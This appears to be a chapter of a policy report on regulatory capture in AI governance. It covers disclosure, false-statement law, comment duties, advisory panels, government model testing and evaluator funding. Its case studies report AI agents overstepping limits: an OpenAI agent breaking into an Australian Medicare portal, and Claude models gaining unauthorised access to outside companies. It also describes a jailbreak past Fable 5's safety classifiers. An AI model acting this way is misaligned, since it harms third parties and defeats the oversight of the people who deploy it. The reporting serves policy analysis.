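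Documents that look damning may also not prove bias. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created America's first railroad regulator, because the regulator would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it records only what a man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen. An email in which an AI company's lobbyist boasts that an agency listens to the company would have the same limitation.

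An agency's citation of a company's comment is weak evidence that the comment changed the rule. The political scientist Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. *Honest Brokers* reports that he found about two thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came without any change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect a rule in court. If an investigator compared drafts and found a change that a developer wanted, they would still have to rule out the influence of everyone else who had asked for it.

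## Disclosure, penalties for false statements and balanced panels

The law could shift the work of checking a developer's comment line by line from officials to the developer. Legislatures can require witnesses to declare their interests, punish them for false statements or oblige companies to report bad news. They can also give someone with different interests a chance to reply. Most of these safeguards work better against lies than against omission or sincere bias.

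### Declaring an interest

The US House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rule, printed on its *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, requires witnesses from outside government to file a disclosure with their written statements. They must list federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing and that they or their organisations received in the past 36 months. Since 2021 they have also had to say whether they are fiduciaries, such as directors, officers or advisers, of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

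The rule requires little disclosure of a developer's commercial stake. A chief executive names his company, which the committee already knows, but doesn't have to say what it would gain from the policy under discussion. The rule also doesn't cover most private money. An academic who owns shares in a developer, or a think-tank researcher whose employer depends on a developer's donations, can fill in the form truthfully without mentioning that interest.

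The Senate, where Altman testified in 2023 and 2025, has no equivalent rule for all its committees. In 2023 Senator John Kennedy got some of the information by asking Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. But a chief executive without shares still wants his company to succeed, and Altman also had large investments in other technology firms.

Lobbying registers cover more of what happens in private. In the United States, lobbyists and the companies that employ them file quarterly reports of their spending, the subjects they raised, and the agencies or chambers they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met or report what they said. The law also exempts testimony, replies to published requests for comment, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. So if an official asks a developer for a technical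 memo about Chinese models, the memo need not appear in any lobbying report. Knowingly breaking the rules can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and doing so corruptly can bring up to five years in prison.

The EU's register is stricter about meetings. European commissioners and senior Commission officials may meet only registered lobbyists, and an organisation that breaks the register's code of conduct can lose its registration and therefore this access. Commissioners and senior officials also publish a list of these meetings, which makes it possible to count how many are with industry. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Corporate Europe Observatory in which 77 percent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, and a finding that industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI that year.

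Officials can use such counts to see whom they have neglected, but not to check whether the lobbyists' claims were true. Registers can also make one interest look like several, because a company and its trade association have separate entries. Wei's interviewees said that large companies may have more control than small ones over trade associations, and that officials often defer heavily when an industry appears to agree.

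Disclosure can even make advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. Those who kept this secret suggested about $20 on average, while those who had to disclose it suggested about $24. The guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. An official who reads a declaration of interest knows in which direction a claim may be biased, but still has to find out by how much.

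### Punishing false statements

Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The speaker doesn't have to be under oath, so the law covers a written response to an agency's consultation. In Congress, it applies only to certain required documents and to committee investigations and reviews, so some testimony about a bill may fall outside it. If a committee swears in its witnesses, as the Senate did with Altman in 2023, they can face prosecution for perjury instead.

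The section also forbids concealing a material fact, but courts have required prosecutors to show that the speaker had a legal duty to reveal it. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out David Safavian's concealment convictions because he had no such duty. Safavian, an official, had not told ethics officers everything about his dealings with a lobbyist. A company that volunteers a comment on AI policy usually has no legal duty to include unfavorable test results.

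Perjury law also does not punish answers that are true but misleading. A lawyer once asked the film producer Samuel Bronston, under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had had one in Zurich, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. In 1973 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction, holding that the questioner is responsible for noticing an evasive answer and pressing for a better one. A senator with five minutes for questions and little technical knowledge may not notice when an AI developer's answer is evasive.

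California's SB 53 goes further but covers a narrower subject. Besides banning misleading claims to the public about safety frameworks, it forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A true statement can mislead by what it omits, so the ban covers some selective disclosure. It exempts only statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere claim with no reasonable basis can therefore break the law as written. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation.

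Of the three claims by Corvane, the invented developer, SB 53 could apply only to the 99 percent block rate, not to those about China's progress or the cost of a testing rule. It would apply to the block rate only if the hacking involved was serious enough to count as a catastrophic risk. California's definition requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

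New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents the law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments bringing it closer to California's law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

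The EU AI Act comes closest to punishing omission. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. It must explain the purpose and set a deadline. Under Article 101, it can fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives an "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answer. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also test the models.

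| Law | Deliberate lie | True but selective account | Sincere exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 1001 | Covered | Covered only if the speaker had a duty to reveal the missing fact | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Covered on catastrophic risk and safety frameworks | Covered if it misleads on those subjects | Covered only if the claim was unreasonable |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | Covered in answers to formal requests | Covered as an incomplete answer | Covered if the company was negligent |

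The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a company with $5 billion in sales could overstate its safeguards to get a 50 percent chance of avoiding a rule that would cost it $30 million. Its expected gain would be $15 million, so a $1 million penalty would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. A fine of 3 percent of its sales, or $150 million, would deter it if the chance of paying were above 10 percent.

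But the Commission has to know what to ask for. If it requests all of Corvane's safety tests, it can fine the company for leaving out its professional hackers' results, but it can't fine Corvane for leaving them out of a lobbying paper. OpenAI's 2022 white paper on the AI Act was not an answer to a formal request, so the Commission could not have fined OpenAI for omissions from it even if the Act had been in force.

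Lawmakers have good reasons not to punish sincere exaggeration. A forecast that Chinese models will overtake American ones within a year isn't false when someone makes it, and prosecutors would have to prove that the speaker didn't believe it. If honest mistakes could lead to prison, the best-informed engineers might refuse to talk to officials. American courts also give people a lot of freedom in how they petition the government. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that competition law did not forbid a deceptive publicity campaign by railroads seeking laws against their rivals, the trucking companies.

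### What OpenAI did not tell Australia

A ban on false statements does not cover a company that stays silent. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, early on June 19, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

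OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions" of past runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Australia waited 83 days for notice of the breach. For the first 54 days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, but it knew for at least the last 29. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) quotes the company explaining that it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, and admitting that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The blog also relays a *Guardian* report that Altman did not mention the breach when he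 met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, in early September. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then, but either way he did not have to say anything false for the government to remain uninformed.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since early reports of a breach are often wrong. The email was also fairly informative. It explained how the model had got in, said the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered supporting evidence. But during the delay, Australia could not check any of this or fix the vulnerability. The company also had an interest in finishing its own account before anyone else could start one.

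The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of disclosure "inadequate". It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a regulator and for standards that would require rapid notice of incidents, including "misaligned behavior", where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The government has not yet set the penalties, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

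A reporting deadline would have shortened the last 29 days of the delay. In the United States, Representative Nathaniel Moran's proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. Under a similar seven-day rule, counted from August 12, Australia would have heard by August 19. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 27, but its law requires reports to California, and only for incidents far more harmful than this one appears to have been.

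A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the first 54 days. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies since April, as described in Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Both companies had the evidence for weeks or months before they looked. A reporting duty alone could even discourage companies from looking, for the reason Pei gave about experts who would rather not find bad news. It would have to come with a duty to monitor agents and review their logs regularly.

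PM&C also recommended building closer ties with developers, including through secondments and technical placements, and encouraging them to set up research in Australia. These measures could bring in knowledge the government lacks, but they also carry risks. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made those offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That may be because experts know which rules would fail, or because some of them come from industry. A government also has more to lose by fining a developer if it has persuaded that developer to open a laboratory.

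### Protecting employees who speak up

An employee can reveal what a company has left out even if no official asks the right question. Just confirming that a test took place can be enough, because in Dye's model a developer can hide a bad result only if the regulator is unsure whether the test happened.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection applies only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. An engineer who had called Canberra about the Medicare portal would probably not have been protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

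Contracts can silence people as much as retaliation can, even long after they leave a company, when they would otherwise have least to fear. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company and threatened to cancel their vested equity if they refused. It dropped the practice after *Vox* reported it.

Whistleblowers are poorly placed to correct sincere bias. If a whole team believes that its safeguards work, nobody on it knows of anything to report. Employees also have interests of their own, such as shares in the company or a grievance against it, so an official should ask them for documents as well as their account.

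### Answering comments in public

When an American agency proposes a binding rule, it normally has to invite comments and answer the significant ones. The text of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires it only to consider them. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how courts added the duty to reply. For decades judges treated failure to answer a serious objection as a sign that an agency had not reasoned properly, and in 2015 the Supreme Court described answering significant comments as a requirement of the Act itself. If an agency ignores a significant comment, a court can send the rule back or strike it down.

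A related doctrine requires agencies to disclose the scientific data behind a proposed rule. If a rule relied on a developer's test results, a rival or a university could examine and challenge those results, unless the agency protected them as trade secrets. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in 2008 that the doctrine had no basis in the Act.

The duty to answer helps against a false or selective claim only if someone files an objection, and well-funded organisations are best able to do that. Levin reports the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg's view that officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants, even during the comment period. Research summarised in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) found that individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent huge submissions that seemed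 aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. These submissions are close to the information capture Wagner described, and the duty to answer may encourage them because each unanswered point is a possible ground for a challenge.

Agencies also often answer comments without changing the rule. In Love's study, most of agencies' citations of comments came with no change. Balla, Beck and colleagues found in *Lost in the Flood* that agencies replied to the vast majority of mass comment campaigns, but that the campaigns had little consistent connection with what the rules contained. But *When Will They Listen?*, which examined rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded much less often.

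These studies count different things. Love counted citations, so a comment that an agency dismissed three times would count as three failures. The 42 percent figure is a share of issues, including small ones. *DOCKET* (2026), which links 42.3 million comments to proposed and final rules, found that agencies used commenters' wording 11 to 26 percent of the time when they rewrote a provision. None of the three can show that a particular company's claim changed an official's mind, and in all of them a comment that persuaded an agency to leave its proposal unchanged would look like a failure.

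AI may also affect whose arguments get into the record. *DOCKET* found that language models, when asked how a rule should change, mostly made points that government and industry commenters had made. They seldom raised those of labour unions, advocates or individuals, and telling a model to play one of these commenters did not help. A citizen who asks a chatbot to draft her comment may therefore file arguments that industry has already made.

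Several of the most important AI decisions fall outside the duty to answer public comments. The White House did not have to answer any of the 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan, because a plan isn't a binding rule. Congress has exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's comment requirements, so the Commerce Department could issue the AI diffusion rule in January 2025 and ask for comments afterwards. Agencies can also skip the proposal stage for other rules if they have good cause, and GAO, Congress's audit office, has found that they do this even for major rules.

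### Balanced committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups of outsiders that advise the American president or federal agencies. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions to be performed, and it requires safeguards against undue influence by special interests. Committees must usually open their meetings to the public and publish their papers.

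The president's science and technology council is a good test of balance in practice. In March 2026 President Trump named the first 13 members of his second-term council. They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the rival chip maker AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. Almost all had founded, run or invested in technology companies. The physicist John Martinis was the main exception, though he had also co-founded a company.

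The council included the heads of two companies that want to sell chips to China, but nobody from Anthropic, the industry's most prominent opponent of such sales. According to the theory of opposed experts, that makes it a poor panel for finding out how much the export controls achieve. It also had no trade unionist or consumer advocate. But the administration can argue that a council meant to strengthen American technology needs people who build it, and under the Act, balance depends partly on a committee's task. The members also have competing interests on many questions, such as whether the government should favour open-weight models.

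Courts can enforce the balance requirement, though some judges have doubted that it gives them a clear enough standard. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had violated the requirement because all its members came from law enforcement. The commission still published its report, with a disclaimer about the violation. An unbalanced committee can therefore finish its work and have influence before anyone stops it.

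### Experts with conflicts of interest

Members of such committees often count as temporary government employees, and it is a crime for them to take part in a matter that affects their own finances. The government can waive this rule if its need for a member's services outweighs the conflict of interest. The rule also covers only matters that focus on particular people or a specific group, such as one company's export licence. It does not cover advice about American AI policy in general, which can be worth far more to a member's company.

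Some scientific bodies have stricter rules. When the US National Academies appoint a panel to advise the government, they must try to exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless they judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it publicly. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses whether substances cause cancer, lets experts with a conflict attend as "invited specialists" and share what they know, but they may not draft the text on the cancer evidence or take part in the evaluation.

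The second arrangement suits AI better than a full ban on conflicted experts, because few people know frontier models well without having worked for a developer. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees saw few credible leaders in AI policy who had no industry affiliation and would not seek an industry job after leaving government. Others pointed out that universities often depend on companies for computing power. A panel could hear OpenAI's engineers explain how they test a model, then send them out of the room before deciding whether the tests are good enough. But the panel would still have only the facts the engineers chose to present, and members hoping for a job at OpenAI would not have to declare that hope.

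### Paying for an opponent

A government can also pay someone to argue the other side. Many American states have an office that represents consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. California's Public Advocates Office can demand information from the companies it opposes, which lets it look for what they left out. California also reimburses outside groups that contribute substantially to a decision on utilities, with money that ultimately comes from the companies' customers.

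An equivalent for AI could hire engineers to challenge a developer's cost estimate or commission a second test of a foreign model. This would address a weakness in the duty to answer comments, that nobody may have the money to write a good objection. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and better access for civil society for similar reasons. The office would need legal access to companies' records so that it could see Corvane's sales figures before arguing about them. It would also need a clear client. Electricity consumers mostly want lower bills, but the public may want faster AI progress, more safety, protection for jobs and a lead over China, and an advocate would have to decide which to put first.

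### What the House of Lords committee proposed

In February 2024 a report on large language models by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended measures against capture inside the British government. The committee was worried about groupthink as well as deliberate influence. It suggested measuring how new policies would affect competition, training officials in the technology, publishing proposed technical standards for consultation, and bringing in outsiders to criticise policies still in development.

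The committee also wanted more openness about people who moved from the industry into powerful public roles. Ian Hogarth, the first chair of what is now UK AISI, had invested in many AI companies, including Anthropic. The committee accepted that some conflicts were inevitable, but proposed that the government publish more about how it would deal with them and confirm within six months of an appointment that it had dealt with them. In its reply that spring, the government relied largely on its existing rules on outside interests and its practice of consulting a range of groups.

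Systematic criticism inside a department is one of the few procedural remedies aimed at sincere bias, because it doesn't depend on proving that anyone lied. A critic can ask which benchmark a developer used, why it compared its model with one Chinese rival rather than another, and what evidence would change the developer's view. But the critic works for the same minister as the officials she criticises, and may find it hard to object to a policy the minister has already announced.

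## Government testing, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Checking a developer's answers to its critics requires testing the model, and several governments now employ people to do this. In June 2026, however, the US government forced a widely used AI model off the market after one company reported a flaw in another's product. It is still unclear how far government testers had checked the report.

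### From a phone call to an order

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him.

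The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, from accessing the models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it had switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

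The department did not publish the letter. Its most likely legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, was a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

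On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Four days later it lifted the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

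### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from the order. But it develops competing models, and some of Anthropic's customers might have switched to them. It may also have feared blame if someone used a model it hosted in an attack.

Amazon has interests on both sides, so an official can't tell which way to correct its report for bias, whereas she could with Nvidia's claims about export controls. The size of Amazon's investment in Anthropic makes it less likely that the company was simply trying to hurt a competitor, but a sincere report can still exaggerate a flaw. Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026)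 cites a Politico report that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials, but did not name them. If six companies had each found a flaw, that would be much stronger evidence than one report that all six had read. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says the other five also found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic said it understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

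### Who checked the report

Kessler told the House committee, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and when a member asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its results had little influence on the decision. Neither account shows whether CAISI tried to reproduce Amazon's result before the letter went out.

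Officials had other reasons to act. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, and Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a foreign telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Amazon's report may therefore have brought forward a decision that part of the government already wanted.

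Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. She is an experienced specialist, but the company under investigation chose her. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement is stronger, but Anthropic is its only public source. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the administration had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations.

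The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything and said the first call had included no details. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the company's claim that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A dated record of what each side sent the other could settle most of this, but neither has published one.

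### Anthropic's warnings before and after

In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months later the company began selling a model of the same class, though it had previously held that no existing safeguards were good enough. After the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said Fable's risks were comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. In Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus argues that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

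Anthropic's statements are consistent if Fable's safeguards work, because the April warning concerned a model without them. The company says it doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and block them. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, to leave a margin for error. It says Amazon's method got past the classifiers only for harmless requests within this margin.

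Anthropic's evidence is that weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws and left out the exploit code, which made Amazon's report sound milder than it was.

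Tests on weaker models show that Amazon's results were not exceptional, but not that the same method would have failed to unlock Fable's more dangerous skills. Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a more direct test in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Testers would take real software with an unfixed flaw that Mythos could exploit and the weaker models could not, then see whether someone using Amazon's method on Fable could exploit it. In its post, Anthropic says the method exposed none of these more dangerous skills but reports no test of this kind.

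An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed Mythos's level of skill. He was judging what the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic considered only what Amazon had obtained from it. The test Mowshowitz proposed would have addressed both concerns.

Anthropic's commercial interest could explain both its warnings about Mythos and its claim that the flaw was minor. The warnings advertised how capable Mythos was. By June, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and it had filed to go public, so it had good reason to call the flaw minor. But a company that believed its safeguards worked would have said much the same.

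Anthropic added a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. As with Corvane's block rate, an official would need to know how often an attacker can try again. Anthropic answers that the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, a claim CAISI could check.

### Three government testers

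CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden's 2023 executive order, and the Trump administration renamed it. It is part of NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. Britain set up UK AISI in 2023 and runs it from its science and technology ministry. The European Commission created the EU AI Office in 2024, mainly to carry out the AI Act.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
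|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to test | None | None | Article 92 of the AI Act |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | No general right |
| Resources | About $15 million in 2026 | Almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff | More than 125 staff in 2025, covering the whole Act |
| Publication | Since June 2026, mainly reports on Chinese models | Research and some test results | Keeps developers' reports confidential |

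Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reports. The rest of its budget is $5 million, half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The administration has asked for $28 million for 2027, according to slides from NIST (2026). A bill before the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

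The NIST slides list "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among the aims of the larger budget. CAISI sells no models, but it belongs to a department that promotes American business, and this could affect which foreign models it tests and how it describes them. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to another department for a similar reason.

On June 2, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the testing to agencies other than CAISI. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop a classified process for measuring hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers, according to the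 Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Gizmodo reports that some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, but it seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's cybersecurity agency. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may not have published the ones it reported.

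### What testers need from the developer

A government laboratory can download an open-weight model and keep it, but it needs the developer to provide access to a closed one. Testers who can use only the public version see how well the safeguards work but may not learn what the model could do without them. For that, they need a version with the safeguards turned off, like those the British and American testers used when they compared Kimi K3 with American models. Anthropic has promised government testers early access to its models and safeguards, along with "a significant compute allocation". This would be very useful to them, but it would also make them more dependent on the company they are testing.

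Testers have little time because every week of testing delays a product. The nonprofit METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. The American scheme allows up to 30 days, and an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90.

Even a long test can miss a rare flaw. Anthropic says that government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Suppose they spent 3,000 hours. If people find such a jailbreak at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none is

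e^(−3000*r*)

This probability falls to 5 percent when *r* is 0.001, so the testers could be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than one per 1,000 hours. But if 10,000 equally skilled people each tried for an hour after release, they would still succeed about ten times at that rate. The testers could therefore have been careful and honest before launch even if someone found a serious flaw within a week.

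Testers also need to know how the developer made the model. If the model was trained on problems like those in the test, a high score may reflect memory, as Irregular found with GLM-5.3. If the developer is still changing the model, the tester may be examining an earlier version than the one the developer sells. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a list of questions about these matters, and METR had to take most of the answers on trust. A company would take a risk by lying in writing, but the tester has to think of the right questions.

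The developer may also control what the tester can publish. METR disclosed that it tested GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. A company has good reasons to check for trade secrets and for details that would help attackers. But if it can block a report entirely, the published reports may be disproportionately favourable, and readers face the problem Dye described, because they don't know whether a missing report means a bad result or no test. A tester could avoid this by agreeing in advance to publish the name of every model it examines and whether the developer asked for changes to the report. The US government has instead moved towards less disclosure. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without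 explaining why.

### Who pays outside evaluators

Governments and developers also rely on private evaluators, whose income may depend on the companies they test. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits. Others, such as Apollo Research and Irregular, do paid work for developers. An evaluator that needs repeat business has a reason to avoid upsetting its customers, even if nobody asks it to change a result.

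A problem of this kind has arisen at Epoch AI, whose estimates of how far China lags might otherwise seem wholly independent to officials. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI disclosed only after the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, including the solutions. It said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that it should have insisted on more openness. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody showed that it had done so. But outsiders could have judged the score better if they had known who funded the test.

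An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some idea of how much payment can matter. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

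The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Testing an AI model is also harder than measuring smoke, and honest experts may disagree about how to do it. Still, a government could copy the whole arrangement by charging developers a fee, assigning the evaluators itself and repeating a sample of their tests. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, though critics worry that the agency now depends on the industry's money.

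A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to have an auditor licensed by CAISI, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. If developers could choose their auditors and paid them directly, the arrangement would resemble the one that worked badly in Gujarat.

### Voluntary access and Article 92

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's answers to its requests for information don't show whether the company is complying. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and can demand access to the model, including its source code, but it must give its reasons and set a deadline. A company that refuses access can face the same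 maximum fine as one that gives misleading answers. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, but it still needs people who can do the tests. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including evaluations, so at least the regulator pays the evaluators.

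When testing is voluntary, developers can withhold any model. They may also give more access to testers they trust, and can give it weeks before release. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, a company can't refuse access, but it may give testers only what the law requires. The AI Office is also likely to use this power mostly on models already in use. The two approaches can work together, because a company that knows the regulator can demand access has more reason to offer it early.

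American officials still have no dedicated procedure for compelling a test. They can only make the cruder threat of stopping foreign access to a model. Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process, which makes that process less voluntary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI doubted that export-control law covers models people use only through an online service, and called the order's legal basis very shaky.

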